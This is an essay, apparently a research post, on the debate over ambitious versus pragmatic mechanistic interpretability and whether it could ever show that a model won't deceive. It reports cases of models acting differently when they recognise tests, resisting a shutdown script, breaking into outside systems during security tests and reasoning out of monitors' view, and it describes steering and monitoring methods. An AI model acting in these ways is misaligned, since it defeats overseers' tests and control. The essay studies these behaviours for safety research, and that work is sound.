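A guarantee based on the listed features covers x̂ but not the error e, which accounted for up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers could delete e and run the model on x̂ alone, but the guarantee would then apply to a much weaker model that nobody wants to use. If they keep e, they have to show that nothing important passes through it. The DeepMind team sees no sign that this error is going away.

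Deception itself may be the hardest part. Segerie quotes an argument by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, about a robot that cleans a factory. The robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, but you can't infer from that how it would act in one. Similarly, a model might behave well because it has worked out that pleasing its overseers is a good general strategy, without having any plan to deceive them later, so there would be no deception circuit to find. A defender could answer that the model's general planning machinery is there all along, and that someone who fully understood it could work out what the model would do when an opportunity came. That may be true, but predicting how a whole system will act in a new situation is much harder than checking that a circuit is absent.

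Some of the reasoning may happen outside the network, as in Segerie's example of a model that looks up a recipe and follows it. This matters more now that models work over many steps with notes and tools, as the DeepMind team also observes.

No current large model fully meets any of these conditions, and better tools might not be enough to meet the last one. We can't yet use the argument to establish that a model will never deceive us, and we may never be able to. But there are more modest reasons to want full understanding, and Gao relies on those.

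### Understanding as a debugger

Programmers often look for a bug by making the program print messages as it runs. Each run gives them a little information, and the picture they build up can be badly wrong. A debugger lets them stop the program and look at its actual state. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would be a similar improvement over testing a model from outside, especially where two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a scheming model, one that hides its real aims from its developers, may act exactly like an honest one while they are watching.

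He also expects understanding to last longer, because knowing why a safety method works gives you a better idea of which changes to the model would break it. Without that knowledge, you are like someone who fixes software by switching settings until the problem goes away. A commenter under Gao's post adds that acting on a warning signal tends to make it less reliable, because training away whatever a detector flags also favours models whose bad reasoning the detector misses. Someone who understands what caused the bad reasoning may be able to fix that cause directly.

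However, interpretability has rarely given researchers advance warning. Segerie complained in 2023 that it mostly explains things after somebody else has found them. Olah's main example of a link between circuits and large-scale behaviour was the bump in the loss curve when induction heads form. According to Segerie, researchers could already see that sudden improvement by tracking the loss and by asking the model to copy random sequences. Gao gives no example of researchers using a mechanistic account of one model to predict a failure in a later one.

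His claim that the field can measure its progress is better supported. One test replaces a model's real activations with ones simulated from the written explanations and checks whether the model still works. Another, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs where the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. If the explanation is right, the model still performs well. Gao admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Segerie mentions that researchers trying to explain induction in a two-layer model revised their hypothesis four times and still recovered only 86% of the loss.

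Gao's main evidence of progress is that circuits have become smaller. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit for choosing "Mary" over "John" had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and it left out the MLP layers. It also didn't explain why the model was considering those two names. Gao says his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, about 250 times fewer.

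In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues did this by forcing most of a model's weights to zero during training, so that each part connects to only a few others. For each task, they then looked for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do the job with everything else fixed at its average activation. They averaged over the whole training text. Wang and colleagues had averaged over sentences resembling the task, which is less strict because those averages still carry the information that the sentence is about two people and needs a name. Gao and colleagues also removed each circuit while leaving the rest of the network alone, and performance on the task collapsed.

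The 250-fold figure compares different tasks in different models, one of which was built to be readable. Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder. The paper also reports a fairer comparison on the same tasks, where circuits in the sparse models were still about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with a similar training loss.

But a small circuit for a chosen task covers only a small part of a model, and Gao says that neurons picked at random are generally much less readable than those in his circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) begins to address this gap by examining single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The same weight can play different roles in different circuits, though, so explaining it on one kind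 of text doesn't explain it fully.

The other difficulty is efficiency. Elhage and colleagues expected that researchers could build models without superposition but that these would perform worse for their size. They thought such models would still be useful for research. The DeepMind team sees no sign that inherently readable models will become efficient enough to compete with the best ones, and Gao doesn't claim that his will. He hopes to produce a readable equivalent of GPT-1, learn what patterns recur in it, and use them to build a readable GPT-2. GPT-1 dates from 2018, so reaching current models this way would take many more steps. His team has also trained "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and an ordinary one and might explain a small part of an existing model.

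### Working on what researchers can measure now

Nanda once shared the ambitious hope. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version is probably dead. His team wants researchers to pick a goal that matters for safety, then a proxy task they can measure today that would show progress towards that goal.

The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for a direction in the activations that represented this awareness. As Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), describes the method, it took little more than a subtraction:

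v = h(prompt saying "this is a test") − h(prompt saying "this is a real user")

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the model's activations at some layer, and α sets how strongly to push. Subtracting v raised the measured rate of misalignment to about 8%. One pair of prompts was enough, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better.

The model's true rate may not be 8%, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the awareness, and changing a model's activations can cause bad behaviour as well as reveal it. The DeepMind team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. The experiment still shows that the 0% was no evidence of good character, and the researchers learned this while understanding very little of the model.

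This is also a partial answer to Segerie, who argued that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it. In many cases he has a point. When the DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down, they read its written reasoning, found a conflict between finishing the task and allowing the shutdown, and made the instruction clearer. The model then complied every time. With Sonnet 4.5, though, ordinary testing itself had failed, and it is hard to write tests so realistic that a model like this won't recognize them as tests. Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful too. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. That makes looking inside models more valuable, but it doesn't follow that researchers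 must understand everything they find there.

A method can also do well on a proxy task without serving the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model thinks something like "I should lie now", which could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every serious liar. They recommend repeatedly checking that the task still measures progress toward the goal. Gao would say that without knowing why the detector works, nobody can tell when it has stopped working. Nanda and colleagues argue that dangerous systems may be only two to five years away, and that even long projects go faster when researchers can see whether they are succeeding. They describe full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and don't want everyone to abandon it, but they want people to judge it by what it achieves on tasks rather than by how closely it reconstructs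 activations.

A successful proxy task can't show that a model will never deceive anyone. Nanda thinks proving this is too narrow a goal for the field. He would rather be ready for when a company catches its model planting a security hole in monitoring code and has to find out whether the model was confused or did it deliberately. This is a sensible use of the tools, but it means giving up, at least for now, on the kind of claim Olah wanted to make.

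### Who would do the understanding?

One reply to Gao questions whether full understanding is a coherent aim. If it means that some person could answer any question about the model, the commenter writes, it is unattainable, because the world is very detailed, a model picks up much of that detail, and no human can hold it all. Even if the person had plenty of time and looked up only what each question required, to be sure of an answer they would have to know that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, which would again require knowing all the detail.

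This is the completeness problem again. The commenter then considers settling for good evidence instead of certainty, but is less hopeful about that than before, because when a researcher switches off one component of a network, others often make up for it, so an important component can look unimportant. The commenter also asks what would still separate ambitious researchers from pragmatic ones if the ambitious ones settled for partial evidence. I think they would differ mostly in what they do next. Gao would spend the coming years on small models and stricter tests, while Nanda would work on the newest models and their present faults. The commenter is glad to have both approaches, and thinks many of the ambitious projects are more likely to carry over to very different AI systems.

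AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) raises a similar objection about size. Researchers want a detailed description of an enormous model that is also short enough for people to grasp, and such a description may not exist. Olah hoped that families and other larger structures would make it short enough. If they don't, the obvious alternative is to have AI systems read the description instead of people.

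Olah preferred a version that humans could carry out themselves, but large networks have too many features for that to be practical. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 280 years to spend one minute on each of 34 million features, and those features come from one dictionary for one layer of one model. Goodfire's studies of neurons already depend on AI to write the descriptions and the test passages.

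Automated methods have also become more like research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which an autoencoder extracts features, a language model proposes an explanation for each, and a scoring step sends the poor explanations back. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) introduces InterpAgent, which forms a hypothesis about a feature, designs experiments to test it, revises it, and keeps a record that people can inspect. Circuits are harder to explain automatically. Software can increasingly find which components matter for a behaviour, but *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that explaining what they do together still largely requires a human.

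It is also hard to tell how good the machines' explanations are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that redid six published circuit analyses, and compares its conclusions with those of the human experts. The agreement looked encouraging at first, but less so on closer examination. In any such comparison, the agent may have read the published answer and remembered it. This matters for Olah's analogy with the four colour theorem. People can use another program to check each step of a computer's proof of that theorem, even if they can't take the proof in, but nobody has a program that checks whether an AI is right about what a neuron means.

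Another proposal is to train the interpreter directly. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a reply to both Gao and Nanda, recommends training an AI assistant on a task that it can do well only by learning how another model works, such as predicting that model's behaviour from its activations. In the paper's example, one half of the assistant has to compress the activations into a short list of concepts, which humans can also read, and the other half answers questions using only that list. The hope is that the assistant will fully understand the model and give people useful answers.

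This would give up most of what Olah wanted from a foundation. An assistant can predict well from things that only correlate with the mechanism, just as a probe can find a "dog head" in a layer that represents only snouts and fur. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) raises a related worry about tools that answer questions about a model's activations in plain language. The thoughts they report may be made up, and the tools can be useful without explaining any mechanism.

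Olah's compromise was to have AI speed up the work while humans verify the important parts. That is closer to what happened than his first preference, but human checks can still miss rare errors. If a person checks 3,000 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. In a list of 34 million, that allows for up to about 34,000 errors, and a deceptive labelling AI would need only a few to hide something. Random checks can therefore support ordinary research with AI-written labels, but not a guarantee that depends on every label being right.

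### A contest that could settle it

Nanda and colleagues point to an existing proxy task that tests understanding, in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers, who didn't know what it was, to find it. That task tests whether researchers can find something that is present, but the ambitious argument is about showing that something is absent. A fairer test would include many copies of a model, only some of them trained to deceive in a rare situation. Auditors who didn't know the situation would have to identify the copies that hadn't been trained to deceive.

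One team could use probes, steering and the model's written reasoning. The other would get an equally capable sparse model and as complete an account of it as anyone can produce. Both teams would have the same budget and could use AI help. After the first round, the organisers would train all the copies further and run the contest again without letting either team rebuild its tools.

If the team with the fuller account certified clean copies more reliably, and its advantage grew in the second round, Gao would have good evidence that understanding carries over. If the simple tools did as well in both rounds, the extra effort would be hard to justify. If both teams kept passing deceptive copies, neither approach could support a claim that a model is safe. The contest would have to start with small models, because nobody could attempt a complete account of a larger one. A win there would not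 show whether the method works on models people actually use.

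## Publishing a vision: reasons, effects at Anthropic and criticisms

Olah published his hopes for interpretability in "Interpretability Dreams" in May 2023, before his team had a working method for separating the features in a language model. He explains that outsiders had trouble seeing where the work was heading. His team was focused on superposition and had written little about how that work would lead to understanding very large models, so the approach could look hopeless at that scale. His answers were scattered across earlier papers, and he wanted to put them in one place.

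Olah believes that a young field gains most when researchers follow their own tastes. This suggests another reason to publish a vision, although he doesn't present it as one. If he is right, it helps to tell people what fascinates you, because others who find it fascinating can join in.

### The informal note

Olah called the essay an "informal note", and his team makes a similar request of readers in its *Circuits Updates*. In January 2024, the team asked them to treat the update like the ideas of a colleague talking for a few minutes at a lab meeting (Anthropic, 2024). The team was still using that sentence in the October 2026 update, in which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a better tool for reading concepts out of a model's middle layers.

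The habit goes back to Distill, an online journal that Olah helped found. Distill published *Zoom In*, *Curve Circuits* and *Branch Specialization* in the Circuits thread, a series of short articles that came out as the work went on. The journal went on hiatus in 2021. Anthropic's team named its own website the Transformer Circuits Thread and still publishes outside researchers' comments on its papers.

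A low bar for publishing makes it easier to report disappointments. In the January 2024 update, Anthropic's researchers described first trying dictionary learning on tiny networks that recognise handwritten digits. They had thought this would be easier than language, but it was harder than they expected. The features looked sensible, with several for different ways of drawing each digit. But to rebuild the activations accurately, the researchers needed either about as many features as there were images or a lot of features active at once. They had also hoped to see an "elbow" in the error curve, a point after which extra features stop helping much, but didn't find one. An elbow would have suggested that the network had a definite number of features. Its absence is useful to anyone who wonders whether features are real or only convenient, but the result would have been hard to publish as a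 paper.

The team can also correct itself quickly. The same update recommended a trick called ghost grads for reviving features that never activate. The researchers soon changed their minds and added a note to the page, and by April they had stopped using the trick.

But people can interrupt a colleague at a lab meeting, and they forget most of what was said by the following week, whereas Olah's essay has stayed online for more than three years. A student course at MIT, MAIA's *Week 6*, lists it as recommended reading, alongside Segerie's critique. Students who read it there may give it more weight than Olah asked for.

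### What the essay recorded and what it may have changed

Anthropic's agenda was already in place when the essay came out. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, chief executive Dario Amodei recalls that the founders made interpretability central from the beginning and soon ran into superposition. In September 2022, eight months before the essay, Elhage and colleagues described the plan to list every feature, and Olah refers readers to their account for the fuller version. The notes the team published alongside the essay already contained a plan for finding the features.

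The team at Anthropic would very probably have trained sparse autoencoders in 2023 without "Interpretability Dreams", so the work that followed the essay isn't evidence that it changed what anyone there worked on. When the researchers announced new priorities in January 2024, they said this was because the team had grown and dictionary learning had started to work.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) reported that the team had hired 10 people during 2023 and now had 17 members. Its leaders estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. The team was still following the programme Olah had described. Its main groups worked on dictionary learning, attention and circuits, and a smaller one was starting to explore whether a different model design would be easier to interpret.

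If the essay had any effect, it was probably outside Anthropic. Someone choosing a career in 2023 could read in one sitting what success in interpretability might look like, without first working through the papers on curve detectors. The field grew, but it might have grown just as much without the essay, because of the dictionary-learning results that October or because language models had become exciting. Separating these causes would require a survey of the people who joined.

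The effect on critics is easier to see. "Interpretability Dreams" gave them one short text to argue with, and three months later Segerie treated the "Olah interpretability dream" as one of the main accounts of where the research was supposed to lead.

The essay started very little discussion. On its LessWrong linkpost, one commenter was excited about neurons for emotions, and another wanted researchers to build more mathematical models that would be easier to decipher. Neither asked whether Olah's plan could work. By contrast, Google DeepMind's announcement of its pragmatic turn drew 41 comments on the same forum. One likely explanation is that Olah reported no new result and asked nobody to change course, whereas the DeepMind team was giving up a strategy that many readers were following.

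### A target date, then a change of direction

Amodei's April 2025 essay also presents a vision, but he wrote it for companies and governments as well as researchers. He says Anthropic's goal is interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bets strongly that within 5 to 10 years it will be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, like an MRI scan for a patient.

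Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so the full scanner might well come years after the systems it was meant to scan. For this reason, he asked for more researchers, laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China that might allow more time. If Olah's hopes were wrong, the main loss would be some researchers' time, whereas Amodei was asking governments to act partly on a forecast.

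Others read the same evidence differently. In their AI Frontiers article the following month, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott point out that DeepMind had announced in March that it was making mechanistic interpretability a lower priority. Two leading companies had moved in opposite directions within about a month.

Amodei set a date for his goal, but it is hard to know what would count as reaching it. An audit that finds eight problems in a model has found most of them if there are ten but very few if there are a hundred, and nobody knows the total. Researchers can get around this by planting the problems themselves, as Marks and colleagues did with their hidden goal. Amodei describes an exercise of this kind in which more than one team found the flaw, some with help from interpretability tools. With enough planted flaws of different kinds, Anthropic could measure a detection rate, although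 planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Amodei doesn't say what rate would be good enough.

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. After years of pursuing ambitious interpretability, the team now focuses on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe how models think at different levels of abstraction.

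One of Lindsey's reasons is that models, not only Claude, are doing more reasoning that they don't write down. He cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. He wants tools that inspect activations directly to be ready before reading models' reasoning becomes much less reliable. He also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

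Another reason is that models have done things that now need explaining. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Such a search can show what a model did, but it may not show whether the model believed it was in a simulation or had noticed the mistake and carried on, which would be much more worrying. Lindsey considers this a natural question for interpretability.

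These would be good reasons to change priorities even if the attempt at full understanding were going well, so the change doesn't by itself show that Olah's programme is failing.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) is an example of the newer work. Its method uses two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a passage of text in place of the list of features. Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model represented the situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

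The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. The tool gives auditors leads to follow up, but it doesn't show which circuits produced the thought, so it isn't the kind of foundation Olah wanted.

### Did the field defer too much to Olah?

After DeepMind announced its change of strategy, one long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability wrote in the comments that the community should reflect on its "genius worship", and named Olah as the example. The commenter argued that the approach had dominated for years and that anyone could have foreseen the outcome. Many readers disagreed.

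The complaint has some merit. In April 2024, about a third of the field's full-time jobs were on one team that Olah helped lead. But people who join a team usually work on its agenda, and that doesn't mean they worship anyone. Researchers elsewhere have also taken different directions. DeepMind dropped the ambitious approach, Gao's team at OpenAI trains sparse models, and Cammarata now rejects the evidence that he and Olah once found together. A field that simply deferred to Olah wouldn't have produced these differences, although most of them took years to appear.

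The complaint is a bigger problem for Olah's own argument about taste. If a famous researcher publishes an attractive account of his taste, newcomers may adopt it instead of developing their own, and then more of them will work on the same questions.

### Curiosity and impossible goals

Richard Ngo gave the best-known defence of curiosity-led work in a comment on Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Segerie had asked how each use of interpretability would make AI safer. Ngo thought this was the wrong way to judge new science, because big breakthroughs make things possible that nobody could have imagined. Nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before it was understood, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Ngo thought safety researchers spent too much effort reasoning backwards from the result they wanted, and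 too little looking for investigations that would give them useful feedback now. He agreed with Segerie that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

We hear much less about curiosity that led to nothing useful than about successes like Galileo and electricity. Another commenter objected more specifically that understanding neural networks would obviously be good, but that doesn't mean most current research is producing understanding that will help with safety any time soon.

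Ngo's argument also supports the research more strongly than it supports the essay. If nobody can foresee what a breakthrough will make possible, an essay that describes those possibilities in advance is likely to get them wrong. Olah partly avoids this problem by calling his ideas speculative and telling researchers not to plan backwards from them. But this makes it less clear what purpose the safety goal serves beyond encouragement.

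A different objection is that a vision essay can make an impossible goal sound like a plan. The commenter who told Gao that nobody could fully understand a large model also disliked it when people describe how good a probably impossible thing would be and then propose trying to make it happen.

Tom Henighan, a member of Olah's team, offers a partial answer in the April 2024 update. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid, called caloric, that flowed from hot things to cold ones. The theory was wrong, but it explained many of the measurements of its time, and Sadi Carnot used it to work out a principle that is still the basis of the theory of heat engines. Henighan says that superposition may well be disproved one day too, but might still be "correct enough" to produce some practical safety gains first.

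This is a good defence of working with a theory that may be false. It is a weaker defence of a vision essay, because caloric theory made predictions that people could compare with measurements. Carnot's result outlived the theory because it was also true of real engines.

It can make sense to keep a few people working on very ambitious goals even if they will probably fail. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that people who would rather wait and simply improve the models should hope somebody else is willing to try the opposite. A commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement worried that large parts of the safety field no longer even aim at something that could solve misalignment, and saw pragmatic interpretability as one more step in that direction. Someone replied that modest measures, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, could still prevent a catastrophe,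 even if nobody could be sure of that in advance. Both commenters may be right, because a field can need modest measures and also some people who remember the larger problem, which essays like Olah's help them do.

### What would make a vision checkable

A goal from Anthropic's safety roadmap is a useful example to follow. On 19 February 2026, the company said it would build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording, with a target date of 1 January 2027, a plan for comparing the two sets of findings, and a statement that the company had "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic reports that it reached the goal on 6 October.

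Anthropic was assessing its own work, and a project lasting less than a year is much easier to specify than a research dream. Even so, someone who had never worked there could understand what the company had promised and ask to see the comparison.

Olah's main promises are harder to check because they are conditional. He expects a lot of structure to appear if researchers can undo superposition, but he doesn't say how anyone would know they had succeeded. When autoencoders trained on the same activations learned different features, a supporter could blame the autoencoders, while a sceptic could say there was no definite list of features to find. He also expects universality to hold "to at least some extent", which almost any result would fit.

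He could have written, for example, that a good method should recover at least 80% of the same features when researchers retrain it from a different random start. He could have given this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2025, and said that he would doubt the idea of a complete list if several good methods had failed by then. Those numbers would have been guesses that he might have had to revise, but readers would have known what he expected and what might change his mind. An informal essay can include such guesses. Cammarata calls his essay a "working hypothesis", and because he gave a figure for how many neurons he could interpret, inneratom-ai could plan a study to test it.

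In a later review of his 2023 post, Segerie went through its claims one by one and gave many of them a rough probability of having been right. He still thought that interpretability doesn't predict how future systems will behave. He was now unsure whether he had been right to dismiss feature enumeration, because sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected. His claims were easier to review because he had deliberately erred on the side of making them too strong, so that readers could dispute specific points. Olah's cautious wording reflected what he knew more fairly, but it gave readers fewer definite claims to check. If authors gave a probability for each of their main hopes, they could be honest about their doubts and readers could still check the predictions later.
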